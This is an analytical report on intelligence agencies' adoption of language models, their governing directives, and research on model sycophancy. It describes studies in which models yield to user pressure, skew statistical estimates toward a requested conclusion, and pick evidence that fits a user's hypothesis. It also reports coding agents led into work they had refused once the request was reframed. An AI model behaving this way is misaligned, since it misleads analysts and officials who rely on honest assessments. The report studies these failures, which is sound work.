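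John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has argued for adopting new technology quickly. In a speech on 30 June 2026 (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026), he said that the agency used to need up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time the technology was out of date. He said the CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", arguing that no approach is free of risk.

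Ratcliffe is right that delay can do harm, since an analyst with an outdated model, or none, also misses things. But an agency can correct errors only after it finds them, and how soon that happens depends on the task. A linguist can spot a bad translation the same day, but a wrong estimate of a foreign leader's intentions may take months or years to discover, and by then the agency may have changed models several times. Few would disagree with Ratcliffe's statement that "only people can decide which path to follow", but a machine may already have chosen much of what those people read.

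### The NSA, the DIA and the geospatial agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has used some form of AI for decades, according to its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. The uses include gathering information on foreign governments, processing languages, searching networks for threats and monitoring the agency's own analysts, according to an undated article from the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group. This list does not distinguish language models from older tools, and the group complains that the public knows little else about how the agency uses AI.

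NSA officials talking about the newest models mostly describe what they want. Kosiba wants "access to all models" and says the aim is to help analysts, not replace them. In September 2026, the agency's cybersecurity chief said that tasks that take days or weeks would go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

Kosiba said that a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, but ExecutiveGov's fuller quotation shows that he was talking about complying with the law. He did not describe checking that the output is faithful to its source, which is also necessary. An officer who confirms that the NSA may hold certain information about an American could still approve a summary that leaves out every caveat in the original.

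There is less evidence about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists it with the CIA and the NSA among agencies that are changing to adopt AI quickly. This suggests that the DIA intends to use AI, but it does not establish which tools its analysts use or for what.

Much of the AI at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, is computer vision rather than language models. Computer vision models recognise objects in images and help analysts track changes at a site. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process in which companies submit these models for the agency to validate. They are easier to test than a language model that writes assessments, because people can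 check the results against the image, for example by counting the ships in it.

In June 2025, ten months before Ellis's speech, Sydney Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense that the NGA was also circulating AI-generated intelligence. Freedberg quoted the agency's director at the time, Frank Whitworth, as saying that "no human hands" took part in one standard template. This was a modest step, because a fixed template leaves a model little room for judgment, but it is another reason to be cautious about Semafor's "first."

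### Chatbots across the Pentagon

The Defense Department has made chatbots available to far more people than any intelligence agency has. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models, at first Google's Gemini, to some three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Few of them are intelligence analysts, but many write papers that commanders and officials read, and a staff officer's summary can influence a decision without the reviews that finished intelligence gets. The next month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

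In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, a false report written with a chatbot's help nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN first reported this in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The false claim that circulated in the US military was that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

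According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), commanders planned to intercept the vessel. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two sources said that military planes were in the air. Officials looked harder at the report only shortly before the operation, and found that the analyst had written it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

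CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the remark about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion. The incident is still the clearest public case of a language model's error getting into operational planning. The people who planned the boarding seem to have treated the chatbot's reading of a manifest as if it were reporting. ICD 203's third tradecraft standard is meant to prevent this confusion of fact and inference. Human checking stopped the operation, but only when armed men were preparing to board.

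Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, described a better record in August 2026. He said that faster intelligence gathering and analysis with AI had allowed missions that would have been impossible years ago. Defense One (2026) reports that he also warned of hostile actors who use simple AI tools to undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. The false report about the ship, which came from inside an American command, could damage that confidence just as much.

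In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that the Pentagon's revised principles for choosing battle targets would also let AI start an action while people monitor it. Currently, people take the first step. Target selection is a different task from estimative judgment, but both depend on someone noticing a wrong identification in time.

### Other countries

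Foreign intelligence services have mostly confirmed that they use the technology but given few details. In September 2024 William Burns and Richard Moore, who then headed the CIA and Britain's MI6, wrote in the Financial Times that their services were using generative AI to summarise material, generate ideas and pick out important information from large volumes of data. They did not describe error rates or the checks their analysts make.

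In 2024 the Australian government published a policy on the responsible use of AI, but it does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community, whose members may choose to adopt parts of it. The public can therefore read the AI disclosures that the tax office must make, but has no equivalent for the intelligence agencies.

The details about Israel's work on language models come from journalists. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had been building a system like ChatGPT, trained on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and they could not establish whether the unit had begun using it. A model trained on a population's private conversations may be very good at dialect and slang. But its training data would depend on what the unit chose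 to intercept, so it could be a poor guide to people who avoid the phone, including anyone planning a surprise attack.

The table sorts the American disclosures by how far each one has got. A dash means only that officials' statements leave the matter open.

| Organisation | In use | On trial | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Osiris, for open-source material; one AI-generated report | More than 300 AI projects in 2025, of many kinds | AI "co-workers" in every analytic platform by about 2028; teams of agents by about 2036 |
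| NSA | AI for language processing and network searches, with the type of model unstated | – | Faster sifting of large datasets; access to all models |
| DIA | – | – | Changes to speed up adoption |
| NGA | AI-generated products from a fixed template; image recognition | Validation of companies' image models | – |
| Defense Department | GenAI.mil, for staff of every kind | – | Wider use of AI in selecting targets |

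### Dependence on suppliers

Because American agencies rely heavily on commercial models, a company's terms of use can limit how analysts use its models, and its training choices affect the output they read. Terms of use led to an open dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to lift restrictions that kept the military from using them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth designated the company's products a supply-chain risk in March, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

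US Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces across Asia and the Pacific, depended on Anthropic's models when the order came. *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the command then had to hurry to become "model-neutral", meaning able to replace one company's model with another's. Ellis said in April that "the whims of a single company" must not decide how the CIA works with AI, and that the agency was looking for several vendors.

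On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

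The majority's point about influence is accurate as a description of the technology, and it applies to every developer, including any that replaces Anthropic. Developers shape their models by choosing the training text, deciding which answers to reward and issuing new versions. An agency can run a copy on a closed network where the developer cannot alter it remotely, but the developer has already shaped that copy through training and will shape the next version too. Whether this influence justifies excluding a particular company is a legal and political question.

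Suppliers can also withdraw services voluntarily. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using the company's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A government that values uninterrupted access will see such withdrawals as a danger, though people worried about mass surveillance may see them as one of the few outside checks on it.

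Having several suppliers lets analysts compare models, a benefit officials rarely mention. If an analyst puts the same question to models from two developers and the answers differ, at least one answer partly reflects the model rather than the evidence. Agreement would prove less, because developers train on much of the same text. If two agencies used the same model and counted their matching assessments as independent, that would be a new form of circular reporting.

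The choice of supplier also has a political side. Politico noted that Trump, Ratcliffe and other senior officials had vowed to remove an alleged left-wing bias from the intelligence agencies, and that Hegseth had called Anthropic "woke". The published accounts contain no evidence that any agency chose a model because its assessments suited the government. But officials who wanted more agreeable analysis could now try to get it by choosing which model to buy, and fewer people would notice that than would notice pressure on analysts.

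### What ICD 505 requires

The main American rules on AI in intelligence work are in ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. ODNI has since made technical amendments to reflect his orders ending federal diversity programmes. Part of the directive's authority comes from section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, which gives the Director responsibilities for AI policy across the intelligence community.

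Under ICD 505, staff "remain responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject a system's recommendations. An analyst can meet this duty for a summary of five cables by reading them, but with a summary of four hundred, the analyst is in practice vouching for something that nobody has checked. Being accountable for errors gives staff a reason to be careful, but the directive does not give them the time to read that many cables.

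Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Intelligence agencies could often invoke those grounds. What counts as substantial influence is also unclear. A draft written by a model surely qualifies. An assessment may not qualify if the model only selected which reports the analyst saw, although that selection can change the conclusion more than drafting does.

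Several of the duties concern record-keeping. Agencies must:

- enter each model in a central registry and track where it came from;
- audit their systems periodically, in a way that their own staff can verify;
- test for unexpected shifts in performance, at intervals that each agency sets;
- keep the link between a system's inputs and its outputs, as far as practicable;
- give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously harm another agency's work.

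If agencies keep these records well, someone investigating a bad assessment could find out which version of which model summarised a particular cable. The investigators of the Iraq estimate had to reconstruct such steps largely from memos and interviews. (Rules for citing AI output in the assessment itself are a separate matter.)

An agency may waive the minimum risk practices for its own systems. Within three days of granting a waiver, it must report the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer.

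Most of ICD 505 does not apply to AI that the public can use without charge, as long as an agency uses it lawfully, on the same terms as everyone else and without modifying it. This exemption makes sense when an officer asks a public chatbot to explain a term in metallurgy, but it also removes the requirement to notify recipients. An analyst could therefore base an unclassified assessment on a free chatbot's answer, and the directive would not require anyone to tell the reader.

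ICD 505 may not have covered the analyst in the case of the Chinese ship. The directive applies to the intelligence community as the National Security Act defines it, and to any other body that the President or the agencies' heads designate. The Act's list does not include a special operations command. Even if the directive did cover the analyst, the duty to tell recipients about the chatbot would depend on whether it was a free public tool or one that the government supplied, although commanders about to board a foreign vessel needed to know in either case.

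The rules on bias also have a gap. ICD 505 prohibits unlawful discriminatory bias and directs agencies to look for "unintended bias", but for "analytic bias" it refers to ICD 203. Under that directive, which ODNI wrote with human reasoning in mind, analysts should be aware of their own assumptions. Analysts can reflect on why they find a theory convincing, but reflection won't show them why a model rates one government's denials as more credible than another's. For that they need tests that ICD 203 does not describe. ICD 505 does require agencies to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203, "when relevant", but it does not specify how to show that a system meets this requirement.

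### What replaced the 2024 framework

ICD 505's risk rules came from two documents that President Biden's administration issued in October 2024. National Security Memorandum 25 set the policy, and a companion framework listed prohibited uses and minimum safeguards. Under the framework, agencies could not distribute reports or analysis based solely on AI output without enough warning for readers to recognise that. This rule was still in force when Ellis announced the CIA's first AI-generated report, so the report should have carried such a warning if no person contributed to its content.

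Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. His replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not name the framework, but the framework seems to count as associated guidance because it was a companion to the rescinded memorandum. Its prohibition on unlabelled machine-written analysis therefore almost certainly lapsed too. ICD 505's duty to notify recipients partly overlaps with that prohibition but has more exceptions.

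It is less clear whether ICD 505 itself still applies. NSPM-11 does not cancel it by name, and ICD 505 also rests on statutes and an older executive order, so its duties on accountability, notice and auditing probably survive. However, its section on risk management requires agencies to apply the use restrictions and minimum practices in the two rescinded documents. That section is also the only one that applied to free public tools. Until ODNI rewrites it, the framework lacks its most specific rules.

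NSPM-11 presses agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also requires them to test what they adopt. No company may disable or materially modify a model that agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help analysts, who can learn how a model behaves only while it stays the same. But agencies must also bring in the newest models quickly and from several vendors, and they start with no record of how each new model behaves on their work.

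The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to "embed ideological bias", but its definitions do not include the term. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure. That definition is fairly easy to apply to a translation system but much less useful for a system that estimates intentions, because failures there take longer to become apparent. As Insurance Journal pointed out, NSPM-11 also does not specify how much human involvement the use of AI requires.

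Commentators disagree about the memorandum. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more "custodial" stance than the administration took in 2025. In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz treats trust as its central theme. Each reading has some support in the text because the memorandum states broad aims and leaves most of the working rules to later documents.

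Those documents had short deadlines. A new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. A training curriculum and standard methods for testing national security AI were due by 3 October. The test methods matter most for analysis, and the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate", so the public may be unable to read some of the rules that bind analysts.

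### No published error rates

No intelligence agency has published error rates from a trial of a language model in analysis. Outsiders do not know how often the CIA's tools misstate a source, how often an analyst catches the mistake, or whether teams with the tools do better than teams without them. ICD 505 requires audits and performance tests, so some agencies may well have such figures. They would have good reason to keep some of them secret, since an adversary could exploit a known weakness. An error rate for one routine task, such as summarising open-source news, would reveal much less.

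Without such figures, readers can infer little about the risk from the number of projects or users. In a hypothetical agency, a model summarises 10,000 reports a day and makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of them. If reviewers check one summary in twenty at random and catch every mistake they see, they still miss about 95 faulty summaries a day. If tired people doing the same job made serious mistakes in 3 per cent, the model would be an improvement, provided that its mistakes were no harder to spot. Outsiders can't tell whether a real agency's model is an improvement.

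Individual stories do not fill the gap. Ratcliffe credited technology with helping the CIA to find an American airman shot down over Iran, without saying whether a language model played any part. CNN's sources came forward about the ship because something had gone badly wrong. Officials choose which successes to publicise, and leaks favour dramatic failures, so neither kind of story shows how the tools perform on an ordinary day. (Experiments outside the agencies, including a German one with an analysis tool, are separate evidence.)

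## Do models tell analysts and policymakers what they want to hear?

Models tell users what they want to hear often enough to matter, but how often depends heavily on the model, its instructions and how hard the user pushes. Intelligence agencies publish no figures on this, so the evidence comes from researchers' tests on medical questions, personal advice, number puzzles and statistical data.

A good model will agree with an analyst who is right that a mobilisation is a bluff, so agreement alone does not show sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a preference, the answer must move towards it, and the move must make the answer a worse account of the evidence, for instance by dropping a caveat or a rival explanation. An answer can meet all three conditions without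 containing a false statement, so checking an assessment's facts will not always expose sycophancy.

### Where sycophancy comes from

For several years the usual explanation for sycophancy was the human ratings that developers use in training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that sycophancy was widespread in the five assistants tested, and that both people and models trained to predict people's choices often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Suppose a user who expects a coup asks whether one is coming, and raters compare an answer explaining that the evidence is thin with one that builds a case for a coup. If they choose the second a little more often than it deserves, training on many thousands of such choices will push the model towards answers like it.

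Newer measurements suggest that this is only part of the story. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human ratings. In the collection with the strongest leaning, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. In the weakest, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right. There were exceptions: on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, voters favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims by 23 percentage points. (Most of these researchers work at Meta, which develops language models.)

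*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, and before they were trained on preferences, they already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models are small, and the developers of the largest commercial models do not publish their training data, so the finding may not apply to those models. If it does, an agency that trains its own model on example answers could introduce sycophancy without collecting any preference ratings.

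Developers can also make a model more sycophantic by training it to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on about 3,700 chatbot replies that another model had rewritten to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve the content. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the difference grew to 11 points.

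As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth probably caused the errors, rather than the retraining itself. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the fifth, the smallest, did worse only on knowledge. An agency that chose a model by such scores could easily miss the warm models' extra errors. The models date from 2024 and are now old.

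Information about the user can have a similar effect on a model without retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with and without a profile of their fictional author. Putting the profile directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised the rate, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. An analysis tool that stores its user's past drafts, or notes on the official they brief, would give the model context similar to those profiles.

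### Is the problem shrinking?

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where another model played a user pressing for a preferred answer. The simulated user sent five messages and adapted to each reply. Failure rates ranged from 26 per cent of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed in 27 per cent. In the most common failure, the model abandoned a sound position because the user insisted, even though the user had offered no new evidence. About 94 per cent of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed nearly all of them.

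These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The researchers generated two versions of each scenario and, where only one had caught out a trial model, kept that one. The scenarios also concern everyday matters such as careers and families, and failures were least frequent in science and technology. With an instruction to put accuracy first, every model improved, and GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell to 3 per cent, although Kimi K3 still failed in 22 per cent. (Whether such instructions work in analysis is a question about working methods.)

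The best comparison of models over time comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend. Comparing old studies with new ones is less informative. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each test sets its own number of turns and its own wording for the user's objection, and that these choices can change the score. Scores from 2023 and 2026 may therefore differ even if the models behave alike.

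### How selected evidence misleads a careful analyst

An analyst can learn to ignore flattery, but a slanted selection of evidence is harder to correct for because every item in it may be genuine. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that such a selection can mislead a person whose only mistake in reasoning is to trust it.

Their argument concerns a Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives. After seeing evidence d, the reasoner multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis, p(h), by p(d | h), which is how likely the evidence would be if h were true. The reasoner then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

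Suppose the evidence is a fair sample of what the world produces. For each hypothesis, the reasoner multiplies the terms p(d | h) across all the items of evidence, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Over many items, the average logarithm settles at a fixed value, which is highest for the hypothesis whose predictions best match the world. As the logarithms add up, even a small difference in the average eventually determines which hypothesis the reasoner favors. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, its probability approaches 1.

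Now suppose the reasoner tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour, and the chatbot replies with evidence typical of what it predicts. The reasoner treats this evidence as a fair sample and updates as before. The favoured hypothesis is bound to predict the evidence best, because the chatbot used it to choose the evidence. The reasoner's confidence rises towards certainty even if the hypothesis is false.

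An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Troops are gathering for an exercise, but an analyst thinks an exercise and an invasion are equally likely. A report about the build-up has a 0.7 probability of being alarming if an invasion is coming, and 0.4 if the troops are only exercising. Each alarming report therefore multiplies the analyst's odds of invasion by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75, and each reassuring report multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5.

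- If the model fetches ten reports that are typical of the truth, four are alarming and six are reassuring. The odds of invasion become 1.75⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 0.15 to 1. The analyst's probability falls from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale.
- If the analyst mentions that they expect an invasion and the model picks ten reports to fit, seven are alarming and three are reassuring. The odds become 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 6.3 to 1. The probability rises to about 86 per cent, which is "very likely".

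The analyst does the arithmetic correctly both times. But if the model would have picked seven alarming reports whatever the troops were doing, the selection contains no information, and the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent. Ten more reports picked in the same way would raise the analyst's estimate to about 98 per cent, or "almost certain".

Batista and Griffiths also show that fitting reports to each person's view can divide a group without changing its average belief. Suppose that half of an office names invasion as its hypothesis and half names exercise, and the model fits its reports accordingly. After one report, the first half would put the chance of invasion at about 55 per cent on average, and the second half at about 45 per cent. After many reports, the office would still average 50 per cent, but it would consist of two confident camps. A manager who asked around would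 hear firm opinions from people who had learned nothing about the troops.

To test whether people are misled in this way, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to solve a puzzle. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, they gave a chatbot their best guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence before guessing again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had different instructions for each of five groups.

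| What the chatbot did | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Chose numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instruction about the numbers | 11.8% |
| Chose numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game in its default manner | 5.9% |

The sequence 8-10-12 fits a guess of "increases by 2", but 2-8-14 does not. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale, while the default group's rose by 5. People whose chatbot was told to praise them did no worse than the default group, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery.

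Several of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that numbers fitting the guess would lead to fewer discoveries than numbers contradicting it, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the default chatbot and the one instructed to confirm was not significant either. The default chatbot did worse than the contradicting one, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The researchers had not registered the comparison between random examples and the default in advance, but the gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

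Fifty-three people also dropped out without giving a final guess, and final confidence ratings were missing for 16 per cent of the random group but 2 per cent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People who felt lost may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random group look better than it was. Dropouts could not easily explain the main result, though. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, counting them would still put the group's success rate at about 25 per cent.

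Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for help verifying it. The same could happen when an analyst asks a reasonable question such as "What reporting do we have that points to an invasion?"

### When a sycophantic chatbot still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann got a much more reassuring result with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and revising a probability. Participants first reported which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before making their final choice, and others did not. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

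Even so, people who talked to the chatbot moved away from their first leanings, and the difference between those who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other shrank by about a fifth. The chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push the two sides further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic removed most of the benefit, so sycophancy did affect people's choices, but with the ordinary chatbot, what people learned seems to have outweighed that effect.

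The results of the two experiments are compatible because the chatbots had different roles. In the number puzzle, the chatbot controlled all the evidence a person saw after the first round. In the decision tasks, people already had the facts, and even a slanted reply could contain an objection they had missed. An analyst who asks a model to argue about familiar reports is more like a person in the decision tasks, although an expert will already have thought of more of the objections. An analyst who reads only the forty reports that a model picked from four thousand is more like a person in the number puzzle.

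### The same data, with a wish attached

Users can reveal which conclusion they want without saying what they believe. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how this affects a model's analysis of data. They invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, some of which merged, and built in the effect of the mergers. Mergers eventually raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three of six departments and had no effect in the others, an average of about 4 per cent across all six.

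The researchers gave the data to 14 models that could write and run statistical code. One request asked the model to "determine" the effect of mergers on prices. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and a third said the user wanted to show that hospitals had not raised them. They repeated each request up to 30 times, then did the same with a copy of the data relabelled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 runs.

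Allen and Peterson scored each model on two measures:

- Accuracy depends on the typical error in the model's estimate for each department under the neutral request. They squared the errors before averaging them and then took the square root, so large errors count most.
- Stability depends on how far the estimates fell when the request changed from "determine" to showing no increase. If a model's estimate dropped from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, it lost three-quarters of its size and the model scored −0.75. A model whose estimates stayed put scored 0.

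The request to show an increase did not count towards the stability score, although it generally raised the better models' estimates.

The more accurate models were often the less stable ones. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no increase. Newer models also tended to be more accurate and less stable than older ones. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model can more easily reach the desired answer if it can identify several defensible ways to analyse the data and infer what the user wants. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and 14 models from four companies are too few to establish a general rule. Developers have since released newer versions of the leading models. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that better analytical ability alone will eliminate sycophancy.

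"I want to show that" could be read as an instruction to argue a case, which the better models were just better at following. Lawyers argue one side honestly, and so does an analyst whose manager has asked for the best case against the agreed view. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present its findings sympathetically, or suggest further analyses, without changing its estimate. By the test of Li and colleagues, whether the model misleads depends on how it labels its work. A low estimate presented as the finding is misleading, whatever the user asked for, but a paper entitled "The best case for no effect" need not be. Because the users stated their wish openly, the experiment did not test how strongly a model reacts to a hint.

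*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) suggests that a prompt can change a model's conclusion without changing its calculations. Two AI agents repeatedly tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. After a change of prompt, one agent declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. The estimates barely changed, so a reader who checked only the figures would have found nothing wrong.

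Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, separated errors of fact from changes of tone. They gave a model summaries of four invented studies with one of four instructions, and collected 480 reports. A second prompt then had a language model compare each report with the correct interpretation. When the instruction asked for a balanced or honest reading, the reports were nearly always factually right. Pressure produced errors in some places and none in others:

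- One study had found a real and consistent effect. With an instruction to be brutally critical, the model cast unwarranted doubt on it in 29 of 30 reports.
- Another study was too small to settle the question. With an instruction to search hard for anything significant, the model misjudged it in all 30 reports. Most of them declared that there was no effect, which was not what the user hoped for and was more than the data could support.
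- In a third study, a separate factor explained the apparent effect. The model got this right in all 120 reports, whatever the instruction.

Tone changed much more readily, shifting in at least 83 per cent of reports on every study under the brutally critical instruction. The results come from a single model, and the objection about following orders applies here too, because the critical instruction told the model to look only for weaknesses. But they show that pressure can change a conclusion even when the evidence for it is strong, and can produce errors in a direction the user did not want.

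Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford with two coding agents. The agents refused direct requests to produce statistically significant results, treating this as scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out.

### Politicisation through a model

Until now, assessments became politicised when people gave in to pressure or anticipated it, as some suspect happened over Iraq. A model could skew an assessment towards what its user wants to hear without anyone intending it. The experiments tested models on their own or with members of the public, so we can only infer how their results apply to intelligence staff.

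The request that starts an assessment, known as a tasking, can reveal the answer an official hopes for, as in "a paper on how sanctions are weakening the regime". An experienced analyst would first ask whether sanctions are weakening it. An analyst in a hurry might paste the request into the prompt, where its wording could influence which reports the model retrieves, what it keeps in the summaries and how it drafts the key judgments. A reviewer would find that the draft matched the summaries and the summaries matched the reports, but this would be weak evidence for the judgments if the wording had influenced all three.

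Models may be most likely to comply with requests that sound like good practice, as the Stanford agents were. It is legitimate for an official to ask for the worst case and for a model to supply it. But someone may later remove the "worst case" label, and a minister may then mistake the worst case for the expected one.

A manager's edits are harder to recognise as pressure because commenting on drafts is a manager's job. Suppose a draft states that a government will "likely" survive the year, and the manager writes, "Too soft. Can we be firmer?" The analyst pastes the comment into the model, which changes "likely" to "very likely". A firmer tone can leave the facts in a statistical report unchanged, but in this estimate it changes the claim itself, raising the stated probability by a whole band on the ICD 203 scale with no new evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models yielded to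 this kind of pressure more often than they failed in any other way. This usually happened after the first reply, so a long exchange of comments gives it more chances to occur.

Pressure from a manager can also make an assessment too cautious. If a manager who doubts a correct warning tells the model to argue against it, the model may produce a long, fluent list of reasons for doubt, as Balani and Panda's model did with the real effect. Israel's intelligence chiefs explained away good warnings in 1973, before language models were available.

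When a policymaker asks a chatbot directly, no analyst rewords the question and no editor reviews the answer. Commanders and defence officials can already do this on GenAI.mil. Their questions may well contain their own views, and a chatbot that stores earlier conversations has more of the personal context that increased agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. A policymaker who dislikes a response can also keep rephrasing the question until the chatbot gives an answer they prefer. This strengthens Betts's worry about competing assessments, because a chatbot can supply as many as the policymaker asks for.

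Conlon and Schwardmann's results are somewhat reassuring. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than the others did. But none of them had a policy to defend, and an official who has already announced one may be much keener to hear that it is working.

A model's bias is in one respect easier to investigate than a person's, because an investigator can remove signs of the user's preferred answer from a prompt, run it again and compare the results. No such test can show what analysts would have written about Iraq in the autumn of 2002 if war had not seemed inevitable. The test works only if the agency has kept the prompt, the documents and the same version of the model. The records that ICD 505 requires should help, but they will not include a minister's private conversation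 with a free chatbot, which the agency may never learn about.

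## How do invented or misreported facts enter an assessment?

A model can mislead even an analyst who asks a neutral question and has no preferred answer. It may invent a fact or attribute a claim to a source that does not contain it, and the false sentence looks like any other in the draft. The way developers train and test models makes these errors much more likely for some kinds of fact than for others.

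### Why models guess

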